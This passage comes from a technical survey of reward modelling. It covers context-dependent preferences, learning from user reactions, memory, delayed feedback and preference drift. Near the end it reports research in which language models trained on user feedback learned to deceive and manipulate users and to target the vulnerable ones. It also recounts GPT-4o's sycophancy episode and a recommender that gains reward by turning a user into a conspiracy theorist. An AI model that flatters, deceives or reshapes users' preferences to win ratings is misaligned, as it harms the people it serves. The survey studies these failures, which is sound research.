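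The first term on the right is the error from judging within the correct context, and the second is the error from picking the wrong one. Suppose the student is writing for the nutrition class, where the true gap in favour of the nutrition draft is 2. The model estimates a gap of 1.5 for the class and −1.5 for the competition. If it picks the right context, its error is 0.5. If it picks the competition, the error rises to 3.5 and it scores the wrong draft higher. Picking the wrong context adds no error when the estimated gap is the same in both contexts, as it might be if one draft were full of spelling mistakes.

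The bound also extends to a model that assigns probabilities to several contexts. The first term becomes an average over the contexts, weighted by their true probabilities. The second term adds up the errors in the model's probabilities, each multiplied by the size of the estimated gap in that context.

A more detailed context makes responses easier to judge but is harder to infer. At the extreme, the context could state which response is better. Judging would then be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as writing the best response.

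To test the judging step, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 20,000 examples, in pairs whose contexts reverse the preference between the same two responses. Without the context, every model they tested scored about 50%. GPT-4 Turbo picked the right response 90.1% of the time when the context was a one-sentence criterion, but only 74.8% when it was a description of the user's situation. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned partly on these examples, reached 98.5% with the criterion and 96.2% with the description.

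The gains on real people's choices depended heavily on where the context came from. For 1,000 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, GPT-4 inferred a context from the prompt and the two responses. This raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 was also given the person's choice, accuracy rose to 90.9%, but this isn't a fair test of prediction because the context could reveal that choice. The results still suggest that the harder step is working out what the person had in mind.

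Some models also made little use of the context they had. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to rate poor responses higher, which should have reversed most judgements. On one benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct still agreed with the original labels 86.5% of the time, compared with 29.3% for the fine-tuned model.

### When context changes how much something matters

Context often changes only how much some feature of the situation matters, not the person's underlying preference. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) describes a robot working in a kitchen. The owner cares equally about safety throughout, but the robot can pass directly over the stove when the stove is off, should keep some distance as the stove warms up, and should stay well away when the stove is on high.

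A conventional method might learn a new reward for each stove temperature. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues instead pass each basic feature, such as distance from the stove, through a learned function that also reads the rest of the situation:

$$r(s)=\sum_i \theta_i\,\phi'_i\big(\phi_i(s),\,s\big)$$

Here s is the situation, φ is the basic feature and φ′ is the calibrated feature, which lies between 0 and 1. The weights θ express the person's priorities and don't depend on the context. The table applies the stove function that the researchers wrote for their simulated users to someone who gives this feature a weight of 2. It compares the greatest possible distance with 80% of it:

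| Stove | Calibrated value at 80% distance | Calibrated value at full distance | Reward gap | Chance of preferring full distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% |
| Half heat | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 63% |
| Full heat | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.52 | 82% |

Ordinary comparisons are an inefficient way to learn these functions because each answer mixes a person's priorities with the effect of the context. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore show the person two situations and ask in which one the robot better respects a single feature. If the feature is distance from the laptop, a robot carrying an empty mug does better than one holding a full mug close to the laptop. If it is distance from the stove, the person can rate two situations as equal when the stove is off in both. The robot learns each calibrated feature once, from about 100 of these questions, and can reuse it for new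 tasks. Each new task needs only a few ordinary comparisons to set the weights.

The researchers tested this on simulated users of a robot arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. The baseline learned a shared representation from several training tasks and received the same number of preliminary questions. After five ordinary comparisons on a new task, calibrated features predicted 80.2% of choices in the best case, while the baseline predicted 65.3%. When context affected all three features of a task, calibrated features did better by 3.9 to 9.8 points.

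Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that their method needs a tenth as many preference comparisons as the rival method to reach the same accuracy. This counts only the comparisons for a new task, so the method reduces the total only if the calibrated features are reused often enough to offset the initial questions. The simulated users also suited the method, since their rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features and they made few mistakes. In the tests where context affected one feature, that feature was specified for the method in advance.

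Twelve people then taught the robot how their preferences varied with context. Their average rating of the result rose from 12.3 out of 28 for the uncalibrated feature to 22.3 after 50 questions, and hardly changed after 100. These ratings show that people can answer the questions, but the study didn't measure how well the robot predicted their later choices.

The participants also differed in how context affected their preferences. Seven described the same general rule for the stove, and the other five each had their own variant. One wanted the robot's hand to stay farther from a hotter stove except when the hand held a spatula. A household robot may therefore have to learn both the calibrated features and the weights separately for each person.

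### The user's next message as a label

Few people will answer 100 questions about a chatbot, but they do react to its responses, and a system can treat these reactions as feedback. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, using each user's next message to label the response before it.

Most next messages reveal little. In a sample of 10,000, a language model classified 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Peng and colleagues then sorted the messages into five levels of satisfaction, counting relevant follow-up questions as mildly positive. They dropped the neutral level, which left about 186,000 labelled responses at four levels, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4).

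These conversations contain one response at a time, so there is no pair for Bradley–Terry to compare. The reward model instead estimates the probability that a response's level y is above each of the first three levels, and adds these up:

$$r = 1+P(y>1)+P(y>2)+P(y>3)$$

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. The model takes as input the conversation so far, the latest request and the response, but it has no input for the user.

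The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, scored 65.6% on a test of factual correctness, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 64.4%. It scored 62.5% on the same benchmark's test of human preferences, below the best conventional model's 64.6%. Reactions in ordinary chats may therefore be better evidence of whether an answer is wrong than of people's taste. For a fixed amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users also produced a better reward model, which fits the earlier result that adding raters helps more than collecting more comparisons from each one.

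A few misleading labels had a large effect. Users often complain when a chatbot refuses a sensitive request, even if the refusal was correct, and these complaints can produce wrong labels. Peng and colleagues found and fixed 572 of them. When they trained the smaller version without this correction, its accuracy on cases where refusing was right fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy on harmless requests rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, because the model had learned to favour answering almost everything.

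Other attempts to learn from these reactions have had mixed results. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' feedback helped on short questions written for a benchmark but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, think that automatic evaluation hides some of the benefit. They inserted errors into good responses and asked a small language model to revise them. It fixed 77.9% of the errors with simulated feedback and 42.7% without. With a larger model, in cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the error, an AI judge preferred that revision just 54.6% of the time.

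A more basic problem is that much of the feedback is personal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to check negative feedback from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% of cases as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of these classifications. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. A reward model trained on pooled feedback could learn from this that ordinary pasta recipes are bad. The vegan request is still useful, but it belongs in that user's profile or the context of that conversation.

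### The same signal from different people

Clicks are even harder to interpret than messages. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti et al., 2022) cites a study in which people clicked on news articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time, and another in which older users clicked more than three times as often as younger ones. A click may show real interest or only curiosity about a headline, depending on the person.

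Personalised interaction-grounded learning learns what each signal means without observing satisfaction directly. It assumes that a given user expresses satisfaction in the same way for all content, so a signal helps identify the item the user saw only by reflecting how they felt about it. The system learns to guess the item from the user and the signal. If the signal more than doubles an item's probability, the system infers that the user was not indifferent. For example, if ten items each start at 10% and a user's click raises one to 35%, the click passes this threshold, but if every item stays near 10%, that user's clicks are uninformative.

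This test can't distinguish delight from anger, so the system also needs at least one definitely negative signal, such as a dislike. In a simulation with 100 users, half used words with the opposite meaning from the other half, and the system separated the two groups of users and the two groups of words.

Maghakian and colleagues also tested the method on data from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users. Compared with a policy that maximised clicks, it reduced dislikes by about 8% and slightly increased clicks. It performed about as well as the service's existing hand-designed reward. An earlier version that recognised only satisfaction and indifference increased dislikes by about a third compared with that reward, because it couldn't distinguish strong negative reactions from positive ones. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*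 (2024) later gave the first algorithms for the personalised setting with a proof that their average shortfall from the best policy shrinks over time.

The assumption that people react the same way to all content is doubtful, as Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge. Someone might click "angry" on a news story because they value the reporting and are angry about the events.

Ratings have a similar problem, since one person's 4 may mean the same as another's 5. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, predict how a given user would rate a single chatbot response from 1 to 5. A language model reads the user's rated conversations about other kinds of task. It compares responses the user rated 3 with those rated 4, and 4s with 5s, and writes down what made the difference for this user. A language model then uses these notes to score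 new responses.

A final step fits the scores to the user's rating habits. If 20% of someone's past ratings were 3s, 50% were 4s and 30% were 5s, the lowest two of ten new responses become 3s, the next five become 4s and the top three become 5s. This step needs a batch of responses to rank, so it can't adjust a single score during a conversation.

The data covered 90 users and 6,474 responses, in Chinese conversations about planning recipes, gifts, travel and learning. The predictions had a correlation of 0.36 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.21 for the best language-model judge that had no information about the user. But reusing the user's ratings from similar past turns achieved 0.33, so much of the gain may come from knowing how generously someone rates. The notes helped more with finding responses that users rated 3 or lower. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses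 and false alarms, the full method reached 0.37 and reusing past ratings reached only 0.24. Even the best correlation, 0.36, leaves about 87% of the variation in ratings unexplained.

### Memories that carry over between sessions

A preference that a user states in one session is often useful in the next, but only for some tasks. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) presents VARS, a system that stores each preference as a condition and an action, such as "solving algebra" and "show each step". VARS retrieves the preferences that seem relevant to a new request and adds them to the assistant's prompt.

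VARS chooses among the memories with a relevance score plus a bonus for the user:

$$\text{score}(m)=\text{relevance}(m,\text{request})+\big\langle \beta_L z_L+\beta_S z_S,\;v_m\big\rangle$$

The vector v represents the memory m, and the two weights β (unrelated to the rationality parameter) set the influence of two user vectors. The long-term vector z_L lasts across sessions, while the short-term vector z_S starts at zero in each session and fades as the conversation continues. After each response, a simple rule converts the user's next message into a reward between −1 and 1. Words like "thanks" count as positive and words like "redo" as negative. A positive reward moves both vectors towards the memories the system just used. VARS therefore learns which memories to use, and has no separate model that scores responses.

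Hao and colleagues tested it on 60 simulated users, who had 43 preferences each on average and worked through 60 sessions of mathematics and coding:

| Method | Tasks completed | Sessions that ran out of turns | Words or word pieces the user wrote per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 |
| Written notes after each session | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 |
| Stored preferences, no user vectors | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188.4 |
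| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 |

VARS and written notes did not differ statistically significantly in completed tasks. VARS did reduce timeouts and user effort by statistically significant amounts, though only narrowly for timeouts (p = 0.046 on a one-sided test). Stored preferences without the user vectors did worse than no memory, which Hao and colleagues attribute to the assistant receiving too many loosely relevant preferences.

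It is less clear why the user vectors helped. The long-term vectors had an average length of 0.0033 after 60 sessions, which seems too small to change many rankings, and they were only weakly related to the preferences that users shared. The simulated users may also be more patient and consistent than real people, so the reduction in effort still needs to be tested with people.

### Links that hold only in the training data

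The main danger in adding context is that the reward model learns a link between context and reward that holds only in its training data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other people and also like detailed answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their choices may wrongly learn that anyone who asks a specialised question wants jargon, including people who are not experts.

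Suppose experts make up 90% of the people who ask specialised questions in the training data. They prefer jargon by a reward gap of 2, and everyone else prefers plain language by the same gap. A model that always favours jargon on these questions is right 80.5% of the time. If the system then opens to the public and only 20% of the people asking are experts, the same model is right 27.2% of the time. Testing on held-out comparisons from the original users would not reveal this problem, because most of the people asking specialised questions in that data are also experts.

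A reward model with good test accuracy can also have problems that appear only once a policy maximises its reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) shows this on three benchmark tasks. The learned rewards predicted held-out preferences well, but policies trained on them behaved poorly, even with large amounts of preference data.

Adding the user's expertise as an input solves the problem in the medical example only if the data include enough non-experts who judged answers to specialised questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this condition overlap. It requires every kind of user to have some chance of judging every combination of prompt and responses. The features of the text must vary in a similar way. If every work-related response in the data has a formal tone, no method can learn from the data alone whether people want a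 formal tone at work.

Conversation logs are especially vulnerable because users write the prompts and then judge the answers. The complaints about refusals in WildChat fit this pattern, since most people who judge a refusal wanted the answer that was refused. Developers can break the link by assigning prompts to raters at random, or by pairing the same prompt and responses with opposite contexts, as in the pizza example. But raters then judge answers to questions they didn't ask, so they have to imagine the context or rely on a written description.

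## Modelling time: history, delayed feedback and changing preferences

A reward model can represent the user and the task correctly and still handle time incorrectly. Whether an action is good may depend on what the system did just before it. People react to the system's behaviour with a delay, and they judge it against what they have already seen. Their preferences may also change over weeks, sometimes because of the system itself.

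### Goals that depend on earlier steps

Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that Markov rewards can't express some goals. One example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes all four policies that do this better than every other policy.

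A smaller example shows why. Suppose a robot lays two places at a table, and its owner wants the plates to match, either both blue or both white. The robot sees only the place in front of it, so the reward for a plate can depend on the place and the colour but not on the other plate. Let b₁ and w₁ be the rewards for blue and white at the first place, and b₂ and w₂ the rewards at the second. For matching plates to earn more than mixed ones, both b₁ + b₂ and w₁ + w₂ must be larger than both b₁ + w₂ and w₁ + b₂. But the two matching totals have the same sum as the two mixed totals, b₁ + b₂ + w₁ + w₂, so no choice of rewards works.

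The obvious remedy is to add the missing history, here the colour of the first plate, to the state. In general, it is harder to know how much history to add. If a system can be in any of ten situations at each step, there are ten billion possible histories of ten steps. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards on arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning.

A sequence model can make the problem manageable by learning which parts of the history matter. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, apply the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to people's choices between two clips of an agent's behaviour. Earlier methods added up a Markov reward over each clip and gave every step the same weight. Kim and colleagues instead use

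$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t w_t^A\,r_t^A-\sum_t w_t^B\,r_t^B\Big)$$

where the reward r at step t depends on everything in the clip up to that step, and the weight w depends on the whole clip. The weights in each clip add up to 1.

Suppose a rater compares two clips of a robot carrying a drink for ten steps. In the steady clip, every step has a reward of 1. In the fast clip, nine steps have a reward of 2, and the step where the robot spills the drink has a reward of −6. If all steps have equal weight, the fast clip averages 1.2, and the rater picks it 55% of the time. If the spill has a weight of 0.4 and the other nine steps share the remaining 0.6 equally, the fast clip's weighted average falls to −1.2, and the rater picks the steady clip 90% of the time.

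The policy trains on the rewards without the weights. This treats the weights as a part of the feedback model that describes how people sum up what they watched. That is correct if the spill is only more memorable than the other steps. If people care about it more, the weight contains part of their preference, and the policy trains without it.

Kim and colleagues trained policies on real people's comparisons, and scored them on the tasks themselves (higher is better):

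| Tasks | Markov reward | History, older recurrent network | Preference Transformer | The task's programmed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Simulated walking and hopping | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot-arm manipulation | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The recurrent network also takes the history as input, but it did worse than the Markov reward on manipulation. Access to history alone is therefore not enough to improve a reward model.

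Comparing clips gets harder as they get longer. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked with five-minute episodes in which an agent followed a person's instructions in a simulated 3D world. The team found any two episodes too different to compare. Raters instead watched one episode and marked moments of progress and moments of error, about 14 per episode. A positive mark between two moments counts as a preference for the later one, so Bradley–Terry still applies:

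$$P(\text{later}\succ\text{earlier})=\sigma\big(U(\text{history to later moment})-U(\text{history to earlier moment})\big)$$

The reward for each step is the change in U. Over an episode these changes add up to U at the end minus U at the start. An agent that keeps dropping a cup and picking it up again therefore gains nothing, provided U returns to the same value each time. The team collected about 5.1 million marks. Agents trained on both the resulting reward and imitation of people succeeded about 92% as often as humans in the same role.

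### Feedback while the agent is learning

A trainer watching an agent live usually reacts 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, according to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017). The robot in that study made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it made between 6 and 24 more decisions before the trainer pressed a button. A system that attached the feedback to the latest action would usually reward or punish the wrong one.

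COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) corrects for delayed feedback in two ways. It assigns feedback to the action from a fixed number of steps earlier, and it spreads the feedback over the actions before that one through an eligibility trace, a running record in which each action's share shrinks by a constant factor at every step. A trainer may want to comment on a single move or on everything in the last minute, so COACH keeps several traces with different rates of decay and lets the trainer choose among them.

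A bigger problem is that the same action can earn praise or criticism depending on what the agent usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing green squares. For the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, alright or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had watched a bad dog gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8, while those who had watched an alright dog gave it −18.3 and those who had watched a good dog gave it −10.8.

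COACH treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, the difference between the value of an action and the value of the agent's usual behaviour:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Suppose the bad, alright and good routes are worth 0, 5 and 10. The alright route has an advantage of +5 if the dog usually takes the bad route and −5 if it usually takes the good one, even though the trainer wants the same thing in both cases. The ratings would contradict each other if a reward model treated them as fixed rewards, and a model of individual raters might wrongly represent two trainers as having opposite preferences.

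The advantage doesn't fully explain the ratings in the experiment. People who had watched an alright dog saw no change in the third round, so the advantage was zero, but their ratings were clearly negative. They may have been annoyed that the dog had not improved. A feedback model for live training may therefore need to account for the progress trainers expect as well as the agent's current behaviour.

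The advantage does predict that praise will fade, because V rises towards Q as the agent adopts a good action, and the difference approaches zero. TAMER, an earlier method, treats feedback as independent of the agent's current behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues found that a TAMER agent could therefore unlearn a behaviour once the trainer stopped praising it. COACH uses the feedback directly to update the policy, so the policy does not change when there is no feedback. MacGlashan's team used COACH to train five behaviours on a physical robot. However, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) finds that COACH can perform suboptimally even when trainers give advantage feedback. The paper proposes an episodic version and proves that it converges for advantage feedback and two other kinds.

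Trainers tend to give less feedback as training continues. They may be satisfied with the agent, but MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue could also be the cause. Silence means that the agent is doing well if the trainer is satisfied, but very little if the trainer is tired. A developer could distinguish the two by having the agent make an obvious mistake late in the session, since a satisfied trainer would probably object. For comparisons, asking some of the same questions early and late would show whether answers become less consistent, and a change in response times might also indicate fatigue. The feedback model could then take the number of judgements already made in the session as an input.

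### Discounting old judgements

Preference drift is a change over time in what a person wants, distinct from noise in how they report it. The standard loss can't represent drift, so an outdated choice has the same effect as a mistaken one. The simplest correction is to give older comparisons less weight.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. If a comparison comes from time step t and the present is step T, their loss is

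$$-\sum \gamma^{\,T-t-1}\log\sigma\big(r(\text{preferred})-r(\text{rejected})\big),\qquad r=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(\text{response})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{response})}$$

Here π is the policy's probability of producing the response, π_ref is the probability under the model the policy started from, and λ is again the strength of the penalty. The log ratio serves as the reward. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 every comparison counts equally. A conventional reward model can use the same weights.

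Son and colleagues set γ to 0.95 for two of their three language-model datasets, so a comparison loses half its weight in about 13.5 steps. A lower γ follows changes faster but relies on less data. The table shows this for a simple average over a long period, with equally noisy data at each step:

| γ | Steps to lose half the weight | Average age of the evidence, in steps | Number of equally weighted steps with the same precision |
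|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 19 | 39 |
| 0.99 | 69.0 | 99 | 199 |

Lowering the decay factor from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts the average age of the evidence by about 80%, but makes the random error in the estimate 2.3 times as large. The right choice also depends on how long a step is. At 0.95, data loses half its weight in two weeks if steps are days, and in more than a year if they are months.

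In their theoretical analysis, Son and colleagues set γ to

$$\gamma=1-\sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}}$$

where d is the number of parameters in the reward and B is a limit on how far those parameters move in total. More drift calls for a lower γ, but the formula assumes that the developer knows B. The guarantee is also weak. The bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, while standard methods achieve the square root when preferences are fixed. For the same total drift, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of 4.

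Son and colleagues simulated all the drift in their experiments. In one experiment, the answers to survey questions about global issues changed gradually from typical American answers to typical German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Discounting predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. In other experiments, the labels switched abruptly from one automatic scorer to another. Discounting was up to about 20 points more accurate when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, and no less accurate when preferences stayed the same.

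The method had an unrealistic advantage on the third dataset, because the researchers calculated γ from the date of the switch. Adding the time step to the prompt made no meaningful difference on the survey data, so giving a model the time as an input evidently doesn't ensure that it learns how preferences have changed.

### How much people's answers change

Simulations can't measure how quickly real preferences drift. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of child dependents and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so that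 people would not recognise the repeats.

Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed every attention check, and 404 of those completed at least three sessions. The results cover only these 404, who were probably more careful than the average rater. When a scenario was repeated, they departed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. Someone who departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time gives different answers on two occasions 32% of the time, which matches the rate in the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

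People changed their answers more often when a scenario was difficult for them, when they considered more features, and when they took longer to respond. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes were more than random noise, but the link with difficulty is weak evidence for this. They measured difficulty by how close the two patients' estimated scores were, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts more reversals when scores are close, even if preferences never change.

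To distinguish a change of mind from noise, they fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. They then checked how often the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 random pairs of patients, and corrected for chance agreement. The models should be similar if a person answers erratically but gives each feature the same importance in both sessions, and should differ if the person has started to care more about, say, waiting time.

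This separation is imperfect, because 60 erratic answers also produce a poorly estimated model. The two measures of stability had a correlation of 0.65, as one would expect if noise affected both. Agreement between the models fell as more time passed between sessions, which is better evidence of drift, though the correlation was only −0.12.

Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median of each measure:

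| Answers to repeated scenarios | Models across sessions | People | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer features, after starting with more |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Relied on many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Relied on many features and changed their importance |

They report a strong increase over time in how far the last group's feature weights had shifted, but the measure adds up all the shifts so far, so it can never decrease.

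The people who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. A developer should follow the change in the first case and perhaps ignore it in the second. The choices look the same in both cases, which Keswani and colleagues consider a fundamental limitation of learning from choices.

People with unstable preferences were also harder to predict. With a separate neural Bradley–Terry model for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. With a single GPT-2 model fine-tuned on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points, though that model made more errors for every group. Much of this gap could come from noise, which no model can predict. Drift, however, should make a model's errors increase with time since training. For people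 unstable on both measures, error rates rose significantly with the number of questions since training in three of four tests, and the fourth narrowly missed significance. The increases for other people were smaller.

These results cover a two-week period and concern a subject on which most participants probably had no settled view. A developer can't use them to estimate how quickly people's tastes in chatbot responses change over a year.

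### When only some preferences change

Discounting old feedback reduces the influence of all of it at the same rate, but a person who used to want short answers and now wants long ones probably still wants them to be accurate. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes discarding only what has become wrong. The system picks one of several chatbot responses and receives the user's rating for only that response. It tracks how much evidence it has about each direction in its feature space. When a prediction error is larger than the user's recent average, the system lowers its confidence in the direction where the error occurred, which makes it more likely to try unfamiliar responses there, and keeps its confidence in the other directions.

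If preferences change in 5 directions out of 128, forgetting uniformly adds about 25 times as much uncertainty as necessary. To test the method, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy used real ratings from PRISM but simulated the drift. After initial training they inverted every rating from a share of the users, so that a response with 85% of the maximum rating now had 15%. The table gives the average rating of the chosen responses, on a scale from 0 to 1:

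| Users with inverted ratings | Random choice | Model never updated | Updated, always picks its favourite | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.548 | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.651 |
| 50% | 0.542 | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.641 |
| 75% | 0.537 | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.667 |

Updating the model at all made the biggest difference. When half the users had their preferences inverted, PEARL also beat a version with a uniform discount of 0.99 by 6 points. Without drift, PEARL scored 0.681, about the same as the 0.684 for always picking the favourite.

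The simulated drift doesn't match the problem that motivated the method. A user whose ratings are all inverted has changed every preference at once, including the one for accuracy, and the drift is partial only in that other users stay the same. PEARL did better with 75% of users inverted than with 50%, probably because the model could then apply one reversed rule to most users, a regularity that real drift is unlikely to have.

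PEARL also needs little evidence to infer a change. Its running average gives 70% of the weight to the latest error, and it lowers its confidence after roughly 40% of interactions. Some of these reductions must be responses to noise, since many PRISM participants gave quite different scores to near-identical exchanges.

*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) tracks users' changing interests as they rate summaries of product reviews. It represents each user as a set of weights on themes such as durability and ease of use, and adjusts the weights after each summary. It first subtracts the user's typical rating, so a 4 from someone who usually gives 5s counts against the themes in that summary. Roy and colleagues tested this with simulated feedback. In a separate study with people, participants preferred summaries written for a given scenario to generic ones in 69.9% of comparisons, but the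 study didn't test whether the system could follow changing interests.

### Systems that change what people want

Discounting assumes that preferences change independently of the system. A recommender or chatbot can also cause the change, and then learn from the new preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. In addition to the usual state s, it has a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects the person's judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can change both:

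$$(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1})\sim\mathcal{T}(\,\cdot\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t),\qquad \text{reward}=R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The formula doesn't specify which θ to use when evaluating an action. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. In his natural state, Bob gives this a reward of −100. Seeing the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives it +100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that step, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Under this scoring, the best policy over three or more steps is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

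Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise long-run clicks have this objective. Shortening the period over which the system plans can remove the incentive, since converting Bob doesn't increase total reward within two steps. But it can create other problems. For example, clickbait gets a click today but reduces the user's trust later, so only a system that plans ahead has an incentive to avoid it.

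Language models can learn to exploit user feedback in a similar way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This is a particular concern for personalised rewards, because information that helps a system serve a user may also reveal how to manipulate them.

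A milder form of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had given good results, though some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

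Sycophancy doesn't require a lasting change in what people want. A user may enjoy praise for a bad business plan and still, on reflection, want to hear about its flaws. Carroll and colleagues connect sycophancy to when raters judge responses. In standard RLHF, raters compare responses after reading them, so a response can earn reward by persuading or flattering the rater before the comparison.

There is also evidence that AI systems change people's opinions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many people would welcome the second change, but it has the same structure as Bob's case with the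 direction reversed, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone which influence is legitimate.

### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, and find a serious objection to each:

| Whose judgement counts | Argument for it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | The system gains by making them easier to please |
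| The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections to being influenced count for nothing |
| The person at the start | Later changes of mind seem to earn the system nothing | It can lock in early views or make the person miserable later |
| The person as they would have developed without the system | It allows for natural growth | The system can't help them improve on that path, and may still influence them badly |
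| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | It rules out manipulation | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |
| The person now, with the future ignored | The system can't plan to change them | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One version of the person, chosen as correct | It can leave out biases and errors | Someone has to choose, and the system may still push the person away from that version |
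| Every version the person could become, each of which must be no worse off than without the system | It allows only influence that all of them accept | If the versions disagree, doing nothing may again be the only option |

Relying on the person's initial preferences can also lead a system to influence that person, even though it seems the cautious choice. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it works to keep him one. Retraining the reward model regularly may not help, because Bob will express the same preference each time.

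Son and colleagues' method mostly follows the latest preferences in its data, but the finished policy then stays fixed while its users continue to change. Tomašev and colleagues model what happens when an assistant keeps updating its picture of the user and also influences them. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of other people, the rules are

$$M\leftarrow M+b\,(V-M),\qquad V\leftarrow V+a\,(M-V)+w\,(E-V)$$

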